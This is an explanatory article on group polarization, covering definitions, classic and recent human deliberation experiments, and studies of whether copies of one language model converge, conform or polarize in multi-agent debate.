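# Group polarization among like-minded people and among copies of one language model

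## What is group polarization, and what could it mean for copies of one model?

Group polarization occurs when discussion moves a group's average position further in the direction the group already favoured. For example, people who oppose a minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after discussing it with each other. Sunstein (1999) gives this example in *The Law of Group Polarization* and describes the pattern as one of the most robust found in deliberating bodies, although some carefully organised discussions among mixed groups of citizens have not produced it.

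The same question now arises for large language models, which are programs trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Developers often run several instances of one model and have them answer a question, read one another's answers and settle on a result. Instances with the same weights (the numbers set by training) are copies. Copies have far more in common than the members of any committee. That might make their discussions an extreme case of like-minded discussion, or it might leave them with so little new information to exchange that their answers don't change. Finding out requires separate names for the different effects of discussion.

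### Further in the same direction

Measuring group polarization requires a scale with a neutral point, such as one from -3 (strongly against) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (strongly in favour). A group's initial lean is the side of 0 its average is on before discussion. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, call any change in the group's mean attitude a choice shift, and keep "group polarization" for a choice shift in the direction of the initial lean. "More extreme" therefore means more extreme than the group was before discussion. A group that goes from +0.5 to +1 has polarized, though most people would call +1 a mild opinion.

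*Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of organised citizen deliberation by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, measures polarization by subtracting a group's mean before discussion from its mean after it. The result is multiplied by +1 if the group began above neutral or by -1 if it began below, so a positive number is polarization and a negative one is moderation. Separately, the study subtracts the standard deviation (a measure of how far apart the members stand) after discussion from the standard deviation before. A positive number here means the spread has shrunk, which the study calls homogenization, or more plainly, convergence.

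Suppose four members start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. A group is like-minded if all its members start on the same side. This group comes close, since three members are in favour and one is neutral.

| Positions after discussion | Mean | Standard deviation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | Convergence with polarization |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Convergence alone |
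| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Convergence with moderation |
| 0, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 1.22 | Polarization without convergence |

An observer who knows only that the members now agree can't tell whether they all ended at 2 or at 1. A group whose members end at 0, 2, 3 and 3 has polarized as much as one whose members all end at 2, because both groups average 2, even though the first group's members are further apart than when they began.

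In everyday speech, polarization means that a society has split into two hostile camps, whereas Sunstein's term describes what happens inside one group. The two are connected, since groups that lean opposite ways move further apart when each polarizes. But research on language models does not always distinguish them. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) simulates a message board and scores polarization by how far the agents stand from neutral in either direction, from 0 (all neutral) to 2 (all at an extreme). If four agents at -1, -1, 1 and 1 moved to -2, -2, 2 and 2, that score would double, but the group's mean would stay at 0, so there would be no group polarization in the psychologists' sense.

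*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) uses "group polarization" in the psychologists' sense. It compares the members' first ratings with the position the group agrees on, and also with the members' individual ratings after the discussion. Both comparisons are useful because a group can announce a position that its members do not hold when they answer alone.

### Conformity and groupthink

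Conformity occurs when a single member of a group drops its own answer for the one that others give. Sunstein recounts the best-known demonstration, by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people had to match the length of a line. They normally erred less than 1 percent of the time. When everyone else in the room was secretly working with the experimenter and backed an obviously wrong line without giving a reason, the error rate rose to 36.8 percent.

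Sunstein argues that group polarization "is not a matter of conformity", since members move past the mean of their first positions instead of settling on it. This is right as a definition, but conformity can also shift the mean, because a conforming member usually follows the majority rather than the average. If three members hold 2 and one holds 0, the mean is 1.5. When the fourth member adopts the majority's position, the mean rises to 2, and conformity alone has polarized the group. If three members hold 1 and one holds 3, the mean is again 1.5, but the same conformity lowers it to 1. An experimenter therefore has to track individual members as well as the average to find out what caused a shift.

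Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularized in 1972, describes a process in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives and decide badly as a result. Group polarization is a safer term for software because it doesn't imply a motive or a bad outcome. Researchers can measure whether copies of a model changed their positions without first settling whether a program can want agreement.

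### Why more extreme need not mean wrong

Sunstein says that a shift toward an extreme may be for the better, and thinks group polarization probably helped fuel the antislavery movement. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the example of a group that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 8, how likely a product is to reach a certain level of sales in Europe. If the members' median before discussion is 6, the group's judgment will usually be 7; if the median is 3, it will usually be 2. The move from 6 to 7 makes the forecast better if the product reaches the target and worse if it doesn't.

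On a question of fact, researchers can count correct answers before and after discussion. The main concern is wrong unanimity, in which all members give the same false answer. This can happen without polarization or even discussion, because copies may pick the same wrong answer from the start. Many of the factual tests that researchers give to language models use multiple-choice questions. Group polarization has no meaning on these questions because options A to D have no neutral point and no direction, so experiments that use them can show only convergence, conformity and wrong unanimity.

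Questions of value have no answer key. Luskin and colleagues propose as a yardstick the "full-consideration" attitude, the one a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, but they concede that nobody ever observes it. Researchers can still measure the direction and size of the shift, and the spread of opinions. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) took this approach. Copies of one model rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good, for instance by pushing one person to their death to save five. Some copies rated the dilemmas alone, while others discussed them in pairs or threes for six rounds and then gave a private rating. On dilemmas of direct personal harm, the ratings were higher in groups. This is a choice shift, but it is also group polarization only if the solitary copies were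 already above the scale's midpoint of 4. A rise from 5 to 5.5 would be polarization, while a rise from 3 to 3.5 would be a move towards neutral.

Value questions also rest on facts, and researchers can track those. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke ethical and news issues into single facts, divided these among the agents and checked which ones remained after the discussion. Up to 72 percent of the facts that mattered most to an issue dropped out, while the agents' positions converged. Such agreement is poor evidence that the agents considered the issue well, whether or not one shares their view.

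### What copies share and where they can differ

Copies of one model have the same weights, so adding more copies to a group adds no new knowledge from training. The copies share everything training produced, including correct information, errors, the arguments they tend to produce first and the way they tend to phrase them.

Copies with the same weights can still differ in their prompts and context. In its prompt (the instructions at the start), one copy may be told to propose a solution and another to offer criticism. The prompt may also assign a persona, a character or opinion such as a cautious economist's, which changes what the copy says but adds nothing to what it learned in training. Context, meaning all the text a copy has when it answers, may differ too, as it did when Wan and colleagues gave each agent its own share of the facts.

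The last source of difference is random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero the software always takes the most probable piece, and higher values make less probable pieces more likely to be drawn. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) ran teams of ten identical instances at a temperature of 0.4, because strictly deterministic copies with the same prompt would have produced identical text and had nothing to debate. Even at temperature zero, five instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o given identical prompts disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The likely cause is that a model running on shared servers does not repeat its arithmetic exactly from one call to the next.

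Sampling several copies can expose a slip in a calculation, since another copy may not make it, but it cannot supply a fact that training never put into the weights. Copies may therefore form a closed group, meaning one whose members receive little, from outside or from each other, that could correct a view they share. How closed the group is is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task. A partial measure is the effective number of independent voters, which is how many independent voters would carry as much weight as a group whose errors are correlated. Ten copies that always went wrong on the same questions would count as one voter.

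### Voting, debating and thinking again

The simplest way to use several copies is to let them vote without discussion. Each copy answers once without seeing the others' answers, so it cannot conform to them, and the most common answer wins. Voting tends to filter out scattered mistakes, but a mistake that most of the copies make still wins.

Multi-agent debate adds an exchange of answers. The procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which mostly used three instances of the model behind ChatGPT. Each instance first answers alone. The software then pastes the others' answers and reasoning into each instance's prompt and asks for an updated response. This step can be repeated with the latest answers, up to a set number of rounds, and a vote can settle any remaining disagreement.

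One of their examples is a math problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595. In the first round, one instance answered 225 and the other 595. After reading the other solution, the first instance corrected its number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. In the third round it switched to 595, and the two agreed.

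The peer may have helped the first instance correct its error, but the first instance also had two further attempts at the sum and might have found the mistake alone. A debate gives each copy both its peers' responses and another chance to think, so researchers cannot separate the two effects by comparing only the answers before and after the debate. Du and colleagues also tested a single instance that reflected on its own answer, and a majority vote among several instances. Neither comparison included a group in which every member reflected alone before the vote.

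A reflection control measures how often instances change their answers without peer influence. Each instance revises for as many rounds as in the debate, but without seeing the others. Hao and colleagues included this control in their experiment. Starting from the same first answer, each of five instances revised under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other four answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them. The experiment covered 1,040 of the questions on which the five had disagreed, giving 5,200 cases. Instances changed their answers in 46.85 percent of cases when they saw their peers' answers, and in 36.98 percent when they revised alone. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed all the changes in the first group to the peers.

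They therefore used a stricter test, counting a case as conformity only if the instance kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer when it could see one. That happened in 960 of the 3,277 cases where the instance had kept its answer alone, or 29.3 percent. This figure probably still includes some noise, because an instance that kept its answer once alone might have changed it on another try.

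The control mattered even more for the group's final answer. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote on the first answers was right 76.22 percent of the time. A vote after the full exchange of reasoning was right 77.35 percent of the time, but so was a vote after solitary reflection, so the small gain is not evidence that debate helped.

The control has to match the debate closely, because wording alone changes the result. When Hao and colleagues asked instances to answer again, 8.8 percent of answers changed; when they explicitly asked them to reconsider, 16.7 percent did. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore used the same revision prompt with and without peers. They also added a condition in which instances received other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether a longer, busier prompt is enough to change an answer. Researchers also cannot correct for changes that occur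 without peers by using figures from someone else's experiment. On the same set of questions, 11.91 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers changed without peers, compared with 74.07 percent of Qwen3-Plus's.

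## Do like-minded people become more extreme when they talk?

Psychologists discovered group polarization while studying risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He used short stories in which someone must choose between a safe option and a riskier but more attractive one. In one, an engineer can keep a secure job on a modest salary or join a new company that may fail. Readers state the lowest chance of success at which they would advise the engineer to move, so an answer of 3 in 10 is riskier than 7 in 10.

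Stoner's participants, all men, first answered alone, then discussed each story in a group until they agreed on an answer, and then answered alone again. In 12 of 13 groups, the agreed answers were generally riskier than the members' first answers. The members' private answers after the discussion were also riskier, so they had not simply gone along with a decision they didn't believe in. Other researchers repeated the result, which became known as the risky shift.

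The name was too narrow, because groups became more cautious on some stories. In one, a couple is thinking of marrying despite recent sharp disagreements. In another, a man with severe stomach pains has to decide whether to board a plane. Most people lean towards caution on these two stories before any discussion, and discussion makes them more cautious still. Across the stories, groups shifted further in the direction they initially leaned.

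In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the shift did not depend on risk. They had small groups of French secondary-school students discuss President Charles de Gaulle and, separately, Americans. The students marked their attitudes on a scale with a neutral midpoint, which the chance-of-success scale had lacked. After discussion, their mildly favourable attitudes to de Gaulle became more favourable, and their mildly unfavourable attitudes to Americans became more unfavourable.

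David Myers and George Bishop (1970) studied group polarization in racial prejudice among American high-school students. They used a questionnaire to group students with similar levels of prejudice, then had the groups discuss racial questions. The gap between the more and less prejudiced groups widened, as it does when groups that lean opposite ways both become more extreme.

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, *Group Polarization*, is the usual reference for the size of the effect. It pooled 33 independent results from 21 articles that tested two explanations of the shift, one based on the arguments people hear and the other on how they compare themselves with others. Isenberg concluded that both contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. His figures therefore measure how strongly groups respond when an experimenter manipulates one of these factors, not how far an ordinary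 like-minded group will move, although writers sometimes cite them for that.

### Ten groups in Colorado

Most of this early work used students. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports an experiment that David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran in 2005 with 63 citizens of two Colorado cities: Boulder, known as liberal, and Colorado Springs, known as conservative. The researchers screened participants to check that they fitted their city's reputation, then formed five groups in each city, usually of six people.

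Every group discussed three issues: whether the United States should sign an international treaty on global warming, whether it should have affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should be able to enter civil unions. Members first recorded their opinions privately on a ten-point scale. The group then talked about the issue for about 15 minutes and tried to reach a common position. Afterward, members privately recorded their opinions again.

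On all three issues the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which left the two cities further apart. The shift was clearest on the climate treaty, which people in Colorado Springs were on average close to neutral about before they talked and firmly against afterwards. The spread of opinions within the groups also fell, so discussion produced convergence as well as polarization. People gave their second ratings privately, so the shift was more than a public compromise.

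The experiment supports only limited conclusions. Members of a group influence one another, so the 63 participants provided ten independent observations. They all came from two cities with unusual politics, and the researchers had picked people who fitted that pattern. There were no mixed groups, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from like-mindedness and how much any short political discussion would have caused. It does show that ordinary adults can polarize very quickly on real political questions.

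By then Sunstein had called the pattern a "law of group polarization", though he allowed for exceptions. He expected two opposed camps of equal size within a group to move towards the middle if their members listened to each other.

Sunstein thought that talk within like-minded groups, which he calls "enclave deliberation", can also be useful. People of low social status tend to speak less in mixed meetings, and others pay less attention when they do speak. Among themselves, they can work out positions that would never have come up in a mixed meeting, which gives the wider public more views to choose from. But he worries that members hear only a small, one-sided set of arguments and adopt views they would not have adopted if they had heard the rest. He proposed keeping the enclaves while making sure that their members also have to deal with people outside them.

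### Like-minded groups with rules and a moderator

The Colorado groups had no moderator or briefing material. Organised citizen forums usually have both, and two Finnish experiments tested whether they make a difference. The experiment on immigration compared groups with different memberships, some of them like-minded, under the same rules. The other, on attitudes to a linguistic minority, used only like-minded groups and varied the rules.

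The immigration experiment took place in Turku in spring 2012. The researchers sent a survey to 12,000 randomly chosen adults in the region, and 4,681 replied. Fourteen questions gave each person a score from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most favourable). The researchers left out people near the middle and randomly assigned volunteers from the two remaining camps to like-minded groups, to mixed groups, or to a control group that only filled in questionnaires. The 207 people who came to the discussions formed ten groups in favour of immigration, five against it, and eleven mixed groups with four members from each camp.

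All the groups began the day with a quiz and a short factual briefing that left out controversial material such as crime figures. They then met for four hours, including lunch. A trained moderator read out rules asking members to respect other opinions, justify their own and stay open to different points of view. Each member proposed a theme for discussion, and the moderator stepped in only if someone dominated or fell silent, or if the conversation stalled.

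Members of the like-minded groups opposed to immigration moved towards accepting it. Their average rose by 0.67 points from 5.05, and three weeks later it was 6.15. Opponents in the mixed groups moved further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters in the mixed groups did not change significantly. Only the like-minded supporters polarized, becoming slightly more favourable. This shift came from the more moderate supporters, while those already strongly in favour did not change.

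Opponents of immigration in the control group, who never attended a discussion, also became more favourable, by 0.49 points. Part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for unusual scores to score closer to the average the next time. Subtracting the control group's change leaves the like-minded opponents with a gain of only about 0.2 points by the end of the day, against about 1.3 for the opponents in mixed groups. Moderated discussion therefore did not polarize the opponents, but it is less clear that discussion among themselves made them more tolerant, at least by the end of the day. Meeting the other side seems to have made a real difference, though the comparison is imperfect because the opponents in mixed groups had, by chance, started further from the middle.

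Supporters of immigration in the control group, who did not talk, became 0.51 points less favourable, while supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable. Relative to the control group, then, supporters in like-minded groups polarized more than their own small shift suggests.

There are other reasons for caution. The people most opposed to immigration were the least likely to turn up, so the five groups of opponents held milder views than opponents in general. Participants may also have felt some pressure to give tolerant answers. The researchers thought this could not fully explain the results, because the surveys were anonymous and the like-minded opponents kept becoming more tolerant after they went home.

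The experiment also tested whether members of like-minded groups reinforce each other's factual mistakes. Across all participants, the share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43 to 63 percent, with similar gains in like-minded and mixed groups. The gains came on questions that the briefing had covered, which suggests that like-minded groups can learn facts when someone supplies them. Like-minded groups also did no worse than mixed ones on two questions that the briefing had not covered, about unemployment among immigrants and the size of their benefits.

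The immigration experiment had no like-minded group that talked without rules. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) included such groups. The researchers sorted participants into a positive and a negative camp by their attitudes towards a linguistic minority. Within each camp, they randomly assigned people to discussions with or without deliberative norms, some face to face and some online. The like-minded groups polarized when they talked freely but not when they had deliberative norms.

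Because participants were randomly assigned to discussion conditions, this experiment is the most direct evidence that the way a like-minded group talks affects whether it polarizes. *Discussions about the Swedish language in Finland*, which appears to describe the same experiment, compares groups that had both discussion rules and a facilitator with groups that had neither, so the experiment can't show whether the rules or the facilitator alone would have been enough.

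### Citizens in mixed groups

The largest body of contrary evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised. Organisers invite a random sample of the public and send everyone balanced briefing material. Participants then spend a day or more alternating between moderated small-group discussions and questioning a panel of experts. They fill in anonymous questionnaires about their opinions before and after the event. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus, and moderators discourage shows of hands.

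Results are available for 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gives 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The group polarized in 45.4 percent of these combinations. If discussion regularly polarized groups, that figure should be well over half. The average shift was 0.022 towards the midpoint on a scale from 0 to 1, or about an eighth of a point on a scale from -3 to +3. Convergence was a little more common, at 59.5 percent of combinations, but also slight.

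Participants did change their opinions, but not consistently in the direction of their group's initial lean. The average participant's position on an issue changed by about 0.2 on the same scale, roughly ten times the average shift towards the midpoint.

This is strong evidence against the idea that discussion by itself makes groups more extreme. It is much weaker evidence about like-minded groups, because the organisers assign people to groups at random and each group is meant to resemble the whole sample. Many groups will therefore have members on both sides and an average near the midpoint. A group that starts at 0.52 counts as leaning in favour but has little lean to amplify. The averages could also hide a minority of lopsided groups that did polarize.

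Polarization can also mean division between political parties, as it does in research on *America in One Room*, a Deliberative Poll held in Texas in 2019. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five major issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the same questions without attending. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported large shifts that brought Democrats and Republicans closer on policy, and a large drop in how much they disliked each other.

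*America in One Room* measured the distance between the views of two parties whose members had been talking to one another. That distance can shrink without any change in a group's average, so the result is not evidence of moderation in Sunstein's sense. It supports his expectation about groups with two opposed camps, but it doesn't show how the Democrats' views would have changed if they had talked only with other Democrats.

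### A group with money to divide

A German experiment again used like-minded groups, but the decision involved real money. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025), 216 people played a version of the dictator game, in which players decide how much of a sum to give away. Each person could keep up to 10 points, worth half a euro each, and the rest went to a local organisation for refugees. They chose alone in the first round. In the second, they chatted anonymously in groups of three and voted on how much each would keep. In the third, they chose alone again.

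Before the experiment, the researchers preregistered two competing predictions. One was that like-minded groups would make more extreme allocations, and the other was that discussion would moderate them. These averages fit the second prediction better.

| Group | Points kept, alone | Points kept, group vote | Points kept, alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, selfish | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
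| Like-minded, generous | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Mixed | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

Groups made up entirely of people who started out selfish voted to keep almost two points less than their members had kept when deciding alone. Regression to the mean cannot fully explain this, because the same people moved most of the way back toward their original choices when they decided individually again. The change in the generous groups was small and not statistically significant.

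The return in the third round of the German experiment shows that discussion did not change what people wanted to do, even though they voted for a more even split while they were in a group. Someone who saw only the group votes would have wrongly concluded that discussion had made selfish people more generous. In the Colorado experiment, by contrast, private opinions had shifted.

Jachimowicz and Puppe think people were following a norm of fairness rather than persuading one another, which may explain the result. The chats lasted an average of about five of the 15 minutes available, and members appealed to fairness more often than they argued for keeping either more or less. Some selfish members hid their first-round choices and proposed keeping less than they had just taken. In this game, fairness obviously means an equal split, which is near the middle of the scale, whereas political questions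 have no such point on which strangers can be expected to agree.

The design also made polarization hard to detect in the selfish groups. They began at 9.04 on a scale that ends at 10, so they could become more selfish by less than one point but more generous by nine. The samples were small too, with 16 groups of like-minded selfish people and 12 of like-minded generous ones. Finally, although the prediction was preregistered, the classification of participants and groups wasn't. The researchers had planned to divide selfish from generous at 5 points, but after seeing the first choices they reclassified everyone around the median, which was 6.

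Earlier versions of the game had mixed results. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui (1997) found that generous members tended to determine the group's decision, whereas Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter (2009) found that teams were more selfish than individuals. Whether a group becomes more moderate when dividing money may depend on details such as who receives it and how the members talk.

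### What separates the groups that polarize

The most systematic attempt to identify when discussion polarizes people is *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a review of 80 empirical studies by the political scientist Didier Caluwaerts and colleagues. Of the studies that reported an effect, 29 found that discussion increased polarization and 31 found that discussion reduced it. The balance varied considerably with the design.

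| Design | Studies | Polarization rose | Polarization fell | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded or otherwise uniform groups | 11 | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% | 19% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% | 21% |

These percentages are shares of studies and do not measure how large the effects were. Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues have also proposed, in a conference abstract, a meta-analysis that would estimate the strength and direction of the effects. The published review could not do that reliably, because many of the 80 studies did not report comparable figures. Its counts also combine the two meanings of polarization and even include dislike between social groups. Some of the groups it classed as "uniform" had members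 who shared a gender or ethnicity rather than an opinion.

The conditions also tend to occur together. Political scientists who study citizen forums usually recruit a mixed group, provide a facilitator and hand out information, while social psychologists are more likely to put a few students in a room for a short task. Caluwaerts and colleagues found that about 59 percent of political science studies reported a fall in polarization, compared with about 16 percent in social psychology. They suggest that journals in each field may also prefer results that match its expectations. The table alone therefore cannot show whether the difference is due to the facilitator or to something else that comes with facilitated studies.

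For facilitation, however, the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues supports the same conclusion and does not have this problem. Together with the review, it gives good reason to think that rules and a facilitator, used together, limit polarization among like-minded people. Without them, like-minded people who discuss a political issue will probably polarize, as they did in Colorado and in the Finnish groups that talked freely. The evidence on meeting online is much weaker. Six of the 14 online studies found more polarization and five found less, so one more study finding less would have made the counts equal.

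The evidence for balanced briefing is weaker than its popularity suggests. Only seven of the 80 studies in the review clearly gave participants no information, too few for a useful comparison. In the immigration experiment, every group received the briefing, and opponents of immigration who learned from the day changed their views no more than those who did not. Among supporters in like-minded groups, however, only those who had learned nothing became more extreme. This suggests that a briefing may guard against polarization, but so far the evidence comes from a subgroup of one experiment.

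Whether a task requires agreement also matters, but the pressure this seems to create doesn't always make a group more extreme. Stoner and the Colorado researchers both asked groups to agree, while Deliberative Polls do not. In the German experiment, groups had to be unanimous in some sessions and could use the median vote in others. Selfish groups were more moderate when they had to be unanimous, keeping 6.8 points instead of the 7.6 they kept under the median vote. Requiring agreement can evidently pull a group towards whatever position its members find easiest to defend, which may be a moderate one.

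A shared norm may explain part of this, including the odd immigration results. In Turku, opponents of immigration moved towards the middle, while supporters became slightly more extreme. In the German experiment, it was mainly the selfish players who moved towards the middle. Many people hesitate to defend selfishness or opposition to immigration in front of strangers, and the Turku supporters' position was easier to defend. This explanation is only a conjecture, and it does not fit every case, since the more prejudiced students in 1970 were not restrained in this way. If it is right, predicting where discussion will take a group would require knowing which positions its members feel free to express, as well as the group's initial lean.

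Polarization may also depend on whether people know that the rest of their group shares their views. Sunstein expected it to be stronger when members feel solidarity with each other. The participants in Turku and in the German experiment were strangers, and nobody told them how the groups had been formed. By contrast, people often join political meetings and online communities to be with others who agree with them. The experiments in which like-minded groups did not become more extreme may therefore understate polarization in groups whose members chose each other.

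## Why do human groups shift, and what do the explanations predict for copies?

Psychologists explain group polarization in several ways. Members might shift because of what they learn from one another, how they want to appear, or which side they identify with, or because one position is easier to defend. Copies of a language model resemble people in only some of these respects, so whether we should expect them to polarize depends on which explanation is right.

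### New arguments

Persuasive arguments theory, which the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, attributes the shift to the arguments members learn from each other. The arguments someone might raise on an issue usually favour one side more than the other. Each member knows only a few of them, mostly for that side, so the group leans that way before it meets. During the discussion, members hear more arguments for that side that are new to them, which gives them more reason to hold their original view.

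Suppose the pool contains ten arguments for a proposal and two against. Three members each know both arguments against it and three of the ten in favour. If a member's position is the number of arguments they know in favour minus the number they know against, each starts at 3 - 2 = +1. If no two members know the same favourable argument, a full discussion leaves each of them knowing nine favourable arguments, and they all move to 9 - 2 = +7. They agreed before they talked, so nobody moved to fit in.

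The size of the shift depends on how much the members' knowledge overlaps. If the first member knows arguments 1 to 3, the second 2 to 4 and the third 3 to 5, they know five favourable arguments between them and the group moves to +3. If everyone knows the same three, the group stays at +1. If everyone already knows all ten, they all start at +8 and the group doesn't polarize, even though its view is the most extreme of the three.

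Real discussions rarely bring out everything that members know. Stasser and Titus (1985) distinguish shared information, which every member has beforehand, from unshared information, which only one member has. Shared information is more likely to come up because more people can mention it. In a group of three, if each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any argument they know, an argument known to one member comes up 30 percent of the time, while an argument known to all three comes up 66 percent of the time. Much of what people hear in a discussion is therefore familiar, so the shift should be smaller than if members shared everything they knew.

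The theory doesn't require anyone to reason badly. Proietti's *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* modelled it formally and showed that groups can polarize when their members update their beliefs in simple and rational ways. Each member in the example had good reason to move to +7 after hearing six new arguments.

Experiments provide good support for the theory. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness affected the shift. The effect of the number of arguments is evidence against a version of the theory in which people average the strength of the arguments they hear, since three equally strong arguments have the same average as one. Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, studied whether the listener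 accepts an argument as valid and whether it is new to them. On their theory, even a very good argument should have little effect on someone who already knows it.

An experiment by Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) is hard for the theory to explain. They varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often each heard the others talk about it. People who expressed their views repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. Under the theory, repeated arguments should have had little effect because they weren't new. People may have thought of further reasons as they restated their views, but the result suggests that hearing new arguments isn't the whole explanation.

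### Counting the same evidence more than once

Repetition could also shift a group if members mistake a repeated argument for further evidence. In the group whose three members all know the same three arguments for the proposal and the same two against, each member hears the other two repeat all five and counts them again each time. Each member's tally is now nine for and six against, so everyone moves from +1 to +3 without learning anything. Counting every argument three times triples the difference, which pushes a group further in whichever direction it already leaned.

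The error can be large. Suppose a witness is three times as likely to report something if it is true as if it is false. A listener who starts at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, after hearing the report. If two more equally reliable witnesses independently say the same thing, the odds should rise to 9 to 1 and then to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. But if all three are repeating one newspaper story, their reports count as one piece of evidence, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A listener who doesn't know about the newspaper will still move to 27 to 1.

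Double counting would explain why repeated arguments had an effect in the experiment by Brauer and colleagues. Another possible explanation is that stating an opinion several times makes people more committed to it.

### Comparing oneself with others

Social comparison theory assumes that people like to see themselves, and be seen, as slightly better than average on qualities their group admires. Someone who thinks the average member is at +0.5 may therefore choose +1. If everyone reasons this way, members who hoped to be ahead of the group learn during the discussion that the average is actually +1 and that they are only typical. Some then move to +1.5 in response to the others' positions rather than their arguments.

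If this is right, people should shift even when they learn only each other's positions. Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt tested this in 1967 by having some groups exchange their choices without discussing them. These groups shifted too, although less than groups that talked.

Burnstein and Vinokur explained such results differently. Someone who sees that others chose differently may try to work out why, and so think of new arguments without hearing any. In an experiment they published in 1975, people who learned the others' choices on an issue shifted if they could then think about that issue, but not if they had to work on a different one. Two years later, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, they argued that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. They were replying to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought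 that the desire to compare well with others drives the shift and that arguments merely make it easier.

The two theories are hard to separate in a like-minded group because both predict a shift in the same direction. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates in total, in which each group combined two opposed camps of similar size. If arguments drive the shift, the camps should learn each other's arguments and move closer. If comparison drives it, the researchers reasoned, both camps should become more extreme, widening the gap. The camps moved much closer together. The groups' overall averages also became more extreme, but by much less.

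The camps moved less on more popular topics. This fits persuasive arguments theory, because people are more likely to have already heard the other side's arguments on those topics. Of these results, this one is also the closest to the case in which everyone starts with all ten arguments.

The experiments are weaker evidence against social comparison, which predicts a widening gap only if people compare themselves mainly with their own camp. Someone who wants the whole group's approval might also move towards the middle.

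Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis found an average correlation with the shift of about 0.75 in tests of the persuasive arguments explanation and 0.44 in tests of the social comparison explanation. Both correlations are large for social psychology. The gap between them may only mean that experimenters found it easier to vary the arguments strongly than to vary people's wish to compare favorably with others.

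### Identifying with a side

According to self-categorization theory, people who think of themselves as members of a group try to match what they see as its typical position. What they see as typical depends on which other groups are present. When an opposing group is present, the position that best represents their own group is one that distinguishes it from the opponents, so it may be more extreme than the group's actual average. Members polarize by conforming to that position. Polarization is therefore a kind of conformity on this theory, although Sunstein distinguishes the two.

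Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson set out the theory's most distinctive prediction in 1990. A group that faces a riskier group should become more cautious, a group that faces a more cautious one should become riskier, and a group between the two should converge on its own average. In their experiment, people converged on riskier positions for stories that favoured risk and on more cautious ones for stories that favoured caution. This result supports the theory only weakly, because the other explanations predict it too.

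A better test keeps the arguments the same and changes only who makes them. In 1984, Diane Mackie and Joel Cooper had students listen to a recorded discussion about standardized tests for university admission. The recording moved their attitudes more when they thought the speakers belonged to a group they were about to join than to a rival group. Persuasive arguments theory can't easily explain this unless people listen more carefully to their own side or find its arguments more convincing.

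### One direction is easier to argue

Sometimes a group shifts because the arguments on one side are more persuasive. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. The jurors gave individual judgments about punishment, then deliberated and reached a verdict. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median of what their members had proposed beforehand, a pattern the researchers called the severity shift. They attributed it to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one.

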